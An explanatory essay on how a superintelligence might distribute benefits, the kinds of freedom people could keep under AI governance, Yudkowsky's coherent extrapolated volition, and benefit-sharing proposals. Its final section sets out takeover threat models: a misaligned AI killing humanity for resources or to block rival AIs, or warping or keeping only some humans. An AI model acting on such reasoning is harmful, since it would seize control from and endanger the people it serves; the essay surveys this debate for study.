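# Would a Superintelligence Favour Some Humans over Others, and Could People Stay Free in a Society It Governs?

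## What selection and freedom mean in this debate

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. None exists yet, as Business Today's *Machine vs. man* noted in September 2026, but philosophers have written about the prospect for decades, and the heads of AI companies now argue about it in public. In this debate, selection means any process, intended or not, by which some people receive the benefits or protection of advanced AI and others do not. The question about freedom is whether people could still run their own lives and countries in a society that a superintelligence governs.

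Two hypothetical cases help to separate the question of selection from the question of freedom. In the first, an AI finds a cure for ageing, but only a tenth of humanity gets it. Everyone else still grows old and dies, while parliaments, courts and elections carry on as before. In the second, everyone gets the cure, but from then on the AI makes every major political decision, including those about taxes, borders, war and what the law forbids.

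In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) supposes that medicine could keep a person's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that risk, a person could expect to live roughly 1,400 more years (1 divided by 0.0007), compared with the 40 or so he assumes the average person has left now. On these figures, a cure that reached only a tenth of people would raise average remaining life across humanity from 40 years to 176, even though the other nine-tenths would gain nothing.

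So who benefits and who decides are separate questions. An elected parliament that feared overcrowding could limit the cure to a tenth of its citizens by lottery, while an AI that nobody elected could give it to everyone. The AI's policy is much better if all that matters is whether people get the cure, but someone who cares only about who is in charge may well prefer the parliament's.

### Superintelligence, alignment and singleton

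The usual definition of superintelligence goes back to *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997), which defines it as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from original scientific work to wise judgement and dealing with others. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it has any experiences. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are not intellects; you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Because the definition covers only ability, it does not settle whether a superintelligence would care about all of humanity, about its owners, or about nothing human.

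Alignment concerns that missing part. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes it as commonly understood to be the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human preferences, values or intentions. The word "human" doesn't specify which humans. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one usage in which an AI is aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users set, and another in which its behaviour has to fit the wishes of its users or developers. Users and developers can want different things, and neither group is humanity as a whole. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues more generally that to ask whether a system is aligned, one has to know for whom, to what degree and by what standard.

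The safest definition of alignment therefore refers to the people an AI's makers intend it to serve. An AI is aligned if it pursues what those people want or value, and misaligned if it pursues something else. An AI that is meant to serve 500 shareholders and does so flawlessly is aligned in this sense, but it may not benefit anyone else.

The third term is "singleton". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligence too strong for anyone to thwart would all qualify. A singleton need not be stifling. Bostrom imagined a machine singleton that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and that its inhabitants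 would hardly notice from day to day.

He saw a real case for having a singleton, since it could stop arms races and other contests that separate states cannot get out of. But a bad singleton would be harder to escape or correct than a bad government in one country. When a single country goes wrong, some of its people emigrate, neighbours overtake it or invade, and better-run societies show its citizens that things could be otherwise. Under a bad singleton, there would be no other society to flee to, compete with it or serve as an example, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Whether the AI in the cure for all is a singleton depends on whether people could take the decisions back, which the scenario doesn't specify. Handover is the transfer of authority over society's main decisions from humans to AI. Letting an AI design a drug or drive a car is delegation, and a society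 can do a great deal of that without a handover.

### Five routes to selection

The world in which a tenth of humanity gets the cure could have come about in at least five ways, and someone trying to prevent it would have to address each one differently.

The builders may have designed the AI to care about only some people. If they told it to look after the citizens of one country, it will cure only those citizens' diseases, and it will not have malfunctioned. The mistake, if there was one, was the builders' choice of whom to serve, and the people they left out would have needed a say in that choice while the system was being designed.

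A misaligned AI, by contrast, might spare some people for reasons of its own. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that if we're lucky the machines "might decide to keep us as pets". An AI that did so might not keep all eight billion of us, just as people who are fond of dogs do not take in every stray.

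A superintelligence could benefit some people over others without favouring anyone itself, because of who controls or owns it. Bostrom warns that a state, an elite group or an individual could gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. The AI would only be obeying whoever controls it. In a milder case, nobody seizes anything, but the AI's owners sell a cure that only a tenth of the world can afford.

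An AI could also hand out the cure by desert or by strength of claim. A rule for doing this is hard to write down, although the approach sounds fairer. Bostrom describes a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition. Each will die at 30 without a certain therapy and live to 50 with it, and only one dose is available. If priority goes to whoever has had fewer years of life so far, the 10-year-old gets the dose. If it goes to whoever has fewer years left, the 20-year-old does. If it depends on total expected lifespan, they tie, because both will die at 30 without the therapy. Bostrom finds the tie most plausible and would sooner lean towards the 20-year-old than the 10-year-old. Many readers will lean the other way. An AI with one dose to allocate would still have to act on some such rule, and someone would lose out as a result.

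Claims about selection can also concern favouring people for their conduct. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom considers a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining. The holdouts get less because of what they believe, even though nobody in particular has decided to punish them.

Finally, people may decline the technology. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) worries about a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions opt out of the technologies that would improve their decisions. The gap then widens, perhaps until there is a "dystopian underclass". Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he is describing people who turn down products like his, but the mechanism seems real. Declining is also easy to confuse with exclusion by ownership. Refusing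 a cure out of distrust is declining, but a woman who refuses because she would have to sign over her house has been priced out. Any count of refusals would therefore need to include the terms of the offer.

### Free will and four political freedoms

In November 2026 AI executives argued in public over whether humans should "surrender" their free will to AI, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Free will in the philosophers' sense is mostly irrelevant to this debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes it as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Philosophers dispute whether that control requires the ability to do otherwise, and whether anyone can have it if earlier causes determine every event. Compatibilists think someone can. Classical compatibilists, such as Hobbes, thought you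 could have done otherwise as long as you would have if you had preferred to.

Whether people have free will hardly depends on who governs them. If determinism rules out free will, people in democratic Athens didn't have it either. A ruler could perhaps take away people's free will by rewiring their brains, but not by setting their taxes and borders. A ruler who controls taxes and borders can still take away political freedom, a term people use in at least four senses.

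In the world of the cure for all, a retired bus driver of 71 has centuries ahead of her. She takes up geology, moves to Chile, and writes a weekly column insulting the AI, which does nothing to stop her.

The bus driver has options, in that nobody stands in the way of what she might do. This is roughly what Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty in the 1958 essay that set the terms of the modern debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) explains why the definition covers what she might do and not only what she wants to do. If freedom meant only that nobody blocks what you actually want, a slave could become free by learning to want nothing more than she already has. So the bus driver's freedom depends on all the options open to her, including those she will never try.

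Autonomy is a person's ability to form and follow her own plans without coercion or manipulation. The philosopher John Christman ties it to how desires come about, whatever their content. His example is a woman who follows the strict religious doctrines of her family. She is free in this sense if she knew of other reasonable options, could really have taken them, and weighed them up, but not if indoctrination or deceit produced her wish to conform. Asking her what she wants would not reveal which had happened, because she would give the same answer either way. *Constructive Alignment* points out a similar problem with AI. If alignment is defined as satisfying expressed preferences, the definition cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people come to want. If twenty years of gentle suggestion turned the bus driver's interest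 from politics to rocks, she has lost some of her autonomy even though she still has all her options.

Non-domination requires more. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to track the interests of those affected as they themselves judge them. The capacity is enough even if it is never used, so the slave of a kind master is still dominated. Sparrow applies this to a friendly superintelligence. Citizens can remain free under a government because they can contest what it does and ultimately remove it. Nobody could remove a superintelligence, so the bus driver's only protection would be that it does not want to hurt her. On Pettit's account she is dominated, even though she has her column.

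Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same reasoning would oblige us to hope there is no God, and that domination for the right reasons might not be so bad. He imagines a decadent future humanity about to attack every alien civilisation that might rival it, and argues that it would be better to have an AI that could intervene. He seems right about this case, but it doesn't refute Sparrow's diagnosis, because Luck accepts that people under such an AI are less free and denies only that the loss must be bad.

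Some liberal philosophers instead object to Pettit's idea itself. Interference is never quite impossible, since any stranger on the street could stab you, so they think republicans like Pettit are really concerned with the probability of interference. The two accounts mostly agree about human masters, because unchecked people tend to interfere sooner or later. They disagree most sharply about a reliably benevolent superintelligence, which would have total power to interfere with the bus driver but almost certainly never would. Whether she is free depends almost entirely on which account is correct, and philosophers have not settled that.

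Collective self-government is a people's power to make and change the rules it lives under. Rousseau held that individual freedom lies in taking part in one's community's control of its own affairs. The bus driver has no freedom of this kind, although she has more options than any human in history and has free will, if anyone does. Suppose nine in ten of her neighbours want to dam a river and the AI refuses. The dam isn't built, and she can't stand for any office that would let her change the decision. If the AI had agreed, she would have the dam but still lack self-government, because nothing obliged the AI to agree.

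Berlin's followers point out that a country can also govern itself while oppressing a permanent minority, whose members vote in every election and lose every time. Keeping humans in charge would secure one of the four freedoms for humanity as a whole, but not the other three for each person.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has watched a superintelligence govern anything, or leave anyone out, so the evidence is all indirect.

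Much of the writing in this debate is argument. A good argument shows which beliefs a person must give up to reject its conclusion. Luck, for instance, sets out Sparrow's case as numbered premises and then attacks the one that says we should want to be free. He would amend it to allow for domination in a good cause. This method cannot establish whether any machine will ever have the power that both assume.

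Formal models use explicit, numerical assumptions. Bostrom compares never launching a superintelligence with launching it at once, at a risk *x* that everybody dies. If life expectancy is 40 years without a launch and 1,400 years after a successful one, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means a risk below about 97%. Bostrom also does the calculation with 60 years instead of 1,400, which lowers the limit to about 33%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan.

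A simple expectation like this one also does not account for selection. Each person has 42 expected years if there is a 3% chance that everyone lives 1,400 years and a 97% chance that everyone dies at once. The figure is the same if it is certain that 3% of people, picked by lot, will live 1,400 years and the rest will die at once. Bostrom then gives extra weight to the worse off, a first step towards the theories of fair distribution that philosophers have developed in more detail. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he advised readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

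Experiments can measure how existing AI systems behave, such as how a language model weighs one group's lives against another's, or whether training can get a system to divide money evenly. The results can provide empirical evidence against a theory, which thought experiments can't. But they come from today's systems under test conditions, and applying them to a superintelligence requires a further argument.

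A novelist can describe daily life under benevolent machines for 400 pages, and a reader may discover that she would miss something no theory had listed. Neither models nor experiments do this well. But the machines in a novel are benevolent because the author made them so, which is not evidence about how real ones would behave.

Some company statements carry more weight than others. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Anthropic made this claim in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement can bring legal penalties. Amodei's statement that "turning over governance to AI is a bad idea" comes from a post on X, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He may well mean it, but the post does not bind his company or whoever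 runs it after him.

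## Coherent extrapolated volition and whose wishes count

Whoever builds a superintelligence has to decide whom it will serve. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that it should serve everyone alive, based on what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer. It would act only where those wishes agree. The essay describes a goal but not how to program it, and Yudkowsky was still revising it, warning in May 2004 that it might be badly out of date by late June. In his later account on Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he adds that nobody should try it with a first AI, because it is far too complicated to get right at the first attempt.

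### From what people ask for to what they would want

In Yudkowsky's example, a man called Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred wanted the diamond and guessed wrong about where it was. A helper who knows this would not help Fred by giving him box A.

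The AI would make the same kind of correction for every living person. It would build a model of each person's mind and change the model without changing the person. It would replace the model's false beliefs with true ones, give it more time and ability to think, and make it more like the person that individual wants to be. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so the murder is not part of Fred's volition. The models would also develop together, because people change their minds by living and arguing with one another as well as by thinking alone.

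The AI then looks for agreement among the altered models, but not by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. A wish counts for less if the AI can't predict it with confidence, if it conflicts with the same person's other wishes, or if that person would find it incomprehensible today. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our far-future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive could understand. That would be a reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

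An AI following coherent extrapolated volition would leave the outcome open where people's wishes diverge. On Arbital, Yudkowsky supposes that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but that people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with the choice of toppings. If it found only chaos in people's extrapolated wishes, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

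Holding back still favours the people who benefit from existing arrangements, though. Suppose a company sells a cure for ageing to the tenth of humanity that can pay. The AI would give everyone the cure if extrapolated humanity agreed that everyone should have it, but without any agreement the company would go on selling it to those who can pay.

Yudkowsky meant the process as a starting point. The AI would first ask extrapolated humanity what should replace the process, and the answer could be a constitution, a legislature, a different AI or nothing at all. This led him to retract some of his rules within the same essay. If every large change required a compromise, the world might never move past the programmers' first attempt, so he thought a strong enough agreement might need to be able to rewrite the system all at once.

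People's actual votes would decide little in the meantime. A person's present decision counts for something, but the AI can overrule it if its model of her predicts that she would later be appalled. Yudkowsky expected direct voting to take over as people became wise enough for their votes to match their volitions, and he argued that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god. He also guessed that extrapolated humanity would choose a few background rules and leave individual lives alone, giving people many options. But if the retired bus driver and nine in ten of her neighbours wanted their dam and the AI predicted that they would regret it, the dam might not be built. They could appeal only to better-informed versions of themselves, whom they could not question. Yudkowsky didn't even want the AI to show its reasoning, because he thought people should work out their own philosophy.

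### Why everyone alive, and not only the programmers

Yudkowsky regards programmers as "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote than anybody else. They are also likely to be wrong about something important. Ancient Greek programmers might have told their AI to maximise glorious deaths in battle, and today's programmers cannot be sure that their own ideals will look better in a thousand years.

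Fallibility alone doesn't show that everyone should count, since programmers could correct for their errors by extrapolating only themselves. Yudkowsky's case for including everyone rests on fairness and on wanting to give nobody a motive to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are brilliant, careful and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. "Follow the Qur'an" is useless, because he would ignore it. The advice has to be something he could equally well give them, so they would tell him not to trust his present self, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world in the calculation. Each side expects better-informed people to come round to its own view, so each can accept the procedure. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about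 the mass of the electron but can agree on how to measure it, and concedes that agreement is easier before the result is in.

A good objection in a reader's comment on the same page is that, if the purpose is to prevent conflict, the natural arrangement would give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weights would take away most of the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could wreck the deal. A rich person might propose weights based on present influence, and a traditionalist might want to count everyone who has ever lived. Preventing conflict is therefore a reason to count everyone who could cause trouble, but giving each person an equal share requires a separate argument from fairness.

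Yudkowsky seems to need that argument anyway, because he includes people who couldn't make any trouble, such as infants and tribes that have never heard of AI. He says that ignoring living people because they are powerless would be a rotten way to behave, that they will have to live in the resulting future, and that their relatives might object. Including them also keeps the boundary of whose wishes count simple.

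### Animals, the dead and people not yet born

Yudkowsky would extrapolate only the wishes of humans, so animals affect the outcome only if extrapolated humans care about them. His first reason is that the programmers could be mistaken about what animals are owed. If they are right, extrapolated humanity will see it and protect animals, but if they are wrong, counting animals from the start might make the mistake permanent. He also worries that an extrapolated animal might want something dreadful. Finally, people who want animals to have a say are asking for something that others may not want, so he thinks they should use some of their own influence to pursue it.

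He treats the dead similarly. He points out that the physicist Leo Szilard cannot complain about being left out, and that the living can choose to count him if that seems fair. For people not yet born, the 2004 essay relies on the living, who it says "carry the seed complexity" of everything to come. Later generations could rethink the decisions but would have no vote in the first round.

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, tests this reasoning on two proposals, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI, and one that extrapolates only men's wishes. Perhaps an enlightened chief executive would care about everyone, and enlightened men would care equally about women, but hardly anyone would want to stake the future on it. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position still, because humans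 already factory-farm them for the small benefit of taste, which makes it less safe to assume that reflection would lead humans to care about them. Digital minds, if they can suffer, would be easy to copy in enormous numbers and easy to overlook.

This seems to be a problem for Yudkowsky's boundary. If people get a vote because they could otherwise make trouble, infants shouldn't have one. If they get one because leaving out a being with interests is wrong, it is hard to see why a pig's interests should depend on human goodwill. The best remaining defence is that extrapolating a pig may make no sense, or may produce a mind with little connection to the pig.

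Moret would extrapolate the wishes of every being that can feel, adding future beings as they come into existence. If an AI instead had to please everyone who would exist after its next action, it could create billions of digital minds with very easily met wishes and satisfy those instead of ours. Under Moret's rule, existing beings decide through their extrapolated wishes which new ones to create, knowing that the newcomers will get a say. This guards against accidentally creating so many new minds that their wishes outweigh everyone else's, but it is less clear that it would stop a powerful faction from creating minds that share its views. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe the same problem in ordinary elections, where digital citizens could multiply their votes by copying themselves.

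### Whether a majority could shut out a minority

Even if the extrapolation includes everyone, its outcome could deprive some people of a say. Yudkowsky considered a humanity in which 80% of people remain selfish even after extrapolation, and called it "a real possibility" that they would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. A bill of rights in the first version could forbid this, but then the programmers would be deciding for humanity. He also thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would add a bill of rights itself.

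He is optimistic partly because he thinks hatreds cancel out. Catholics who hate Protestants and Protestants who hate Catholics pull in opposite directions, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up. That may be true of two groups of similar size who hate each other, but when almost everyone dislikes the same small group, the hatred adds up too.

Weighing wishes by their strength protects a minority better. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a few people who care intensely about animals could get them protected, because hardly anyone would gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty. A threatened minority would presumably care at least as much about its own survival. But a rule that gives weight to intense wishes also gives weight to intense wishes to do harm. Thomas Cederborg found an example in one version of the rule, in which delegates for everyone bargain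 and, if the talks fail, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing. The other 99% would therefore do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for a promise not to hurt them. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that nobody should start the bargaining from such a lottery.

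Yudkowsky also wants someone to be able to veto the outcome. In 2004 he suggested a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who might look at the predicted outcome before launch and answer only yes or no. In a more elaborate version on Arbital, the AI works out everyone's joint wish, then checks whether the project's contributors, extrapolated in the same way and weighted by their contributions, would find the result too horrible to allow. If they would, it tries again without the parts of people's wishes that would show no concern for others if given unchecked power. The extrapolated contributors vote on that result too, and if they reject it, the AI shuts down.

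The contributors can block an outcome but cannot steer towards one they prefer. This veto still gives the builders some of the special vote that the proposal originally denied them. Nobody else has a veto, so a minority with no members among the contributors would depend on their conscience.

An AI that followed each individual's wishes separately might protect minorities more directly. Yudkowsky rejects this design as a starting point because a collective process could later choose an individual one, but not the reverse. Any mistake in the individual process's rules for how people affect one another would therefore be permanent. He adds that a six-month-old's wishes may not include growing up.

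### What if there is no common wish to find?

All of this assumes that better-informed people would agree on enough for the AI to act on, which recent critics doubt. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) rejects the idea that there is one coherent set of values to discover and that moral disagreement is a mistake enough clarity would remove. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) had already argued that people hold a detailed morality particular to their own culture. On that view, extrapolating the wishes of a devout villager and a secular banker may make both better informed without making the villager less devout or the banker less secular. *Positive Alignment* (2026) accordingly drops the assumption of a coherent endpoint and plans for many actors with many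 different goals.

Yudkowsky had already accepted in 2004 that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, in which case the attempt should fail safely. But on Arbital he says that if not even the wish to survive is shared, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way of extrapolating. That is a fair reply about survival or food for the starving, but it is much weaker about taxes, borders and religious law, where the critics' doubts seem well founded. If the critics are right, the proposal would yield only a short list of protections, and existing institutions, or whoever is strongest, would settle the rest.

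*Position* (2026), a paper that would align AI with human aspirations, objects instead that Yudkowsky's scheme sets no limits on what the extrapolated wish may require. If the AI concluded that idealised humanity approves of certain kindly lies, it would tell them. The paper proposes minimum requirements that no wish could override: accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. It chooses these because almost any goal depends on them, and it leaves room for many values beyond them. This goes against Yudkowsky's refusal to write anything in beforehand, but people can already check whether a system is accurate, and they can't check an extrapolated wish. However, the four requirements don't settle whose wishes count, because an AI could meet all of them and still exclude a fifth of humanity.

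### Sharing as a bargain

People who will never agree on values may still agree to share the benefits of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed the common good principle. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28*, it holds that people should develop superintelligence only if everyone is to benefit, and should be guided by widely held ethical ideals. Bostrom thought companies could adopt it cheaply. A firm might promise that its shareholders will keep profits up to, say, a trillion dollars a year and that the rest will go to humanity as a whole. Almost no firm expects to earn that much, so the promise costs very little when the firm makes it.

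Bostrom and colleagues later gave more specific criteria for dividing the gains. The first, universal benefit, is that everyone alive at the transition should get a share. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would die with everyone else if a superintelligence destroyed humanity, so fairness requires that she also gain if the transition goes well.

Under the second criterion, magnanimity, a rich future society should satisfy wishes that cost almost nothing and that people oppose only because of the cost. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, which takes about six doublings, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. At that level of wealth, it matters less whether the rich give 1% or 10% than whether they give anything. Magnanimity would protect people whom others merely neglect, but not those whom others want to harm, because expense isn't the reason for refusing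 to help them.

Continuity, the third, means an orderly transition without needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power. It conflicts slightly with universal benefit, since preserving everyone's present rank keeps the poor at the bottom, although a high enough minimum standard of living might make that bearable.

The prudential case for sharing depends on how much people value additional resources. Suppose ten equally matched groups could either split 10 billion units of resources or fight until one group wins them, with each loser keeping one unit, enough to survive. A group with linear utility values every unit equally. A group with logarithmic utility (base 10 here) gains the same amount of utility each time its resources grow tenfold. A third kind of group wants only a long and comfortable life for its members, which takes 10,000 units, and has no use for more.

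| How the group values resources | Utility of a certain tenth | Utility of a one-in-ten chance of everything | Chance of winning at which fighting pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 billion | about 1 billion | above 10% |
| Logarithmic | 9 | 1 | above 90% |
| Satisfied by 10,000 units | 1 (fully satisfied) | about 0.1 | never |

The linear group is indifferent between the certain tenth and the gamble, so the slightest advantage would tempt it to fight. For the logarithmic group, the certain tenth is worth log 1,000,000,000 = 9, while the gamble is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. It would need better than a 90% chance of winning before it gave up its share. The third group would risk losing everything it wants for a surplus it can't use. A larger total makes the logarithmic group more cautious, so with a hundred billion billion units it would need a chance above 95%.

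Most people are probably closer to the lower rows, at least where their own lives are concerned. Bostrom thinks most would rather have an extra 2,000 years of life for certain than a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, even though the gamble averages 3,000 years. He and his colleagues similarly think most people would prefer certain power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives. That is a reason to guarantee individuals some control over their own affairs as well as an income. The case for guaranteeing them a share in government is less secure. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that if human participation only made decisions worse, people might come to see wanting to take part in politics as quaint.

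Some people have unlimited wants. A utilitarian who would use every galaxy to create happy lives gets ten times as much good from ten times the resources. People who want to be the richest person alive can't all succeed, however much wealth there is. Ordinary selfish wants could also grow if digital minds could buy computing power to live longer or become more intelligent.

Even a linear group should share if a fight is destructive and the odds are equal. If war would destroy a fifth of everything, a one-in-ten chance of winning the rest is worth 8% of the original total, less than the certain 10% from an equal split. A linear group with a 30% chance of winning, however, would expect 24% and would refuse an equal split. The logarithmic group would still accept an equal split with a 30% chance of winning, but not if it were 95% sure of winning.

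The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, has published an argument for adopting the common good principle early, while nobody yet has a strong selfish interest in breaking it. A reader of *Superintelligence 28* objected that everyone would support the principle until one party pulled ahead, and that the leader would then keep the gains. The reader proposed entangling the competing projects so thoroughly from the beginning that none could seize control alone.

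## A hostile or indifferent superintelligence that spares some people

Any deal to share the benefits of superintelligence assumes that the AI will keep to it. A misaligned superintelligence that nobody could stop would treat people however its own goals required. It might still spare some or all of them, for reasons that don't all protect the same people: it might care about them slightly, give up almost nothing by sparing them, find them useful, or get something from somebody else in return.

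### What an indifferent AI would do

An AI could be deadly without hating anyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that an AI would kill everyone if it were indifferent to people and wanted energy and matter for some purpose of its own. Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun to collect its light, and the AI could harvest the living world as well, so Soares doubts the common hope that it would mine the asteroids and leave Earth alone.

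His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. Humans alone might pose no danger to the first AI, but a rival could, and Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them all. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every living human would use little energy compared with what human bodies use. That seems right once the AI has its own industry, but in its first weeks it might not have enough guards. Even then, an AI worried only about rivals could kill the few engineers who know how to build a superintelligence and spare everyone else.

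### The price of sunlight

At Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius, so its share of the sunlight is (*r*/2*d*)². With a radius of 6,400 km and a distance of 150 million km, that is about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up that fraction of the Sun's energy to leave a gap for Earth.

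Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is very weak evidence that he would want to give it. Similarly, a superintelligence would give up very little by sparing Earth's sunlight, so a very weak motive could be enough, but an AI with no motive to spare it would still take the light.

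An AI that spared people might lose more from delay than from the sunlight it left them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, expects fast industrial growth to wreck Earth's climate well before anything encloses the Sun. An AI that wanted people to survive would have to build more slowly, and in the meantime some distant galaxies would move permanently out of its reach. In his reply to Soares, Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and estimates that killing humanity would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

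The small amount of energy needed to spare humanity is a reason to spare everyone if the AI preserves Earth, but perhaps only a sample of people if it doesn't. An AI that left a gap in its solar collectors so that sunlight could reach Earth would give up the same amount of energy whether eight billion people lived there or eight thousand, so it would save nothing by reducing the population. But an AI could also keep people alive without keeping Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, so all eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is less than one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that Earth receives. An AI that wanted to save as much energy as possible would therefore move people into a shelter and use the rest of the planet. Each person in the shelter would use additional energy, and if the AI only wanted humans to exist, a few thousand would be enough.

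### Would slight concern be enough?

Since sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources, Christiano thinks the outcome mostly depends on whether it has even a slight preference for or against doing so. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and human societies would spend far more than that on protecting nature, on not killing strangers they hardly care about, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and there are many ways it could come to care about the civilisation that made it. He could see an argument lowering the chance that it does to 50%, but not to 10%.

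The two men returned to the question in the comments on another essay by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Christiano argued mainly from the fact that humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, do care a little about what weaker creatures want. Yudkowsky had attributed human kindness to a series of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another, and he expected an AI with a different history to lack it. Christiano counted about ten such accidents in Yudkowsky's account, and thought that such a long list made kindness look easier to produce. If ten different things each push a mind towards kindness, an AI could miss most of them and still end up slightly kind. This seems a good reply to someone who is nearly certain that an AI won't care, although one species is not much to generalise from.

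People can want animals to live well without caring whether any exist, as another commenter's view of chickens shows. He loathes factory farming and would spend a large part of his wealth to end it, but he would not mind a future with no chickens.

Soares and Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that an AI that liked humans would probably want to make some changes to them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that even people who love nature would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children. Soares expects these changes to produce an improved imitation of humanity, which he doesn't count as survival.

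They also list ways in which a small amount of concern could go wrong, as illustrations rather than predictions. Several would leave some people better off than others. An AI might separate people so that they can't kill one another and then grant everyone's wishes within an energy budget, in which case all but the most cautious would ruin their minds or their lives. Or it might copy everyone into a simulated world and not intervene, and the first to master that world would rule the others for as long as the stars lasted. In both cases, people would survive or rule because they happened to suit the arrangement, not because the AI intended to favour them.

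Christiano thinks this makes helping sound harder than it is. If you try to help someone and they hate it, you try something else, and you don't need to work out their extrapolated volition to learn that they would rather not die. Soares conceded during the exchange that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them. Christiano seems to have the stronger argument about survival, but he says much less about whether the survivors would have lives they would recognise as good, or would live as the pets of a ruler with odd tastes.

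A superintelligence that cares slightly about humans may not protect everyone, depending on what it cares about. Christiano has in mind respect for the preferences of whatever weaker beings actually exist, which covers every living person. A superintelligence that just liked having humans around could keep only some of them. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell steeply once people had cars. The remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy them, which didn't require keeping them all.

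An AI's kindness might also not benefit existing people at all. One participant in the later exchange expected a reflective mind to extend its kindness to all the minds that could exist, and to see nothing special about those alive when it took power. Another asked why an AI that was one-trillionth kind shouldn't also take one-trillionth pleasure in its enemies' suffering, and thought he might prefer a quick death. Christiano agreed that an AI could care about people in ways that conflict with what they want, and said he was only denying complete indifference.

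### Ryan Greenblatt's estimates

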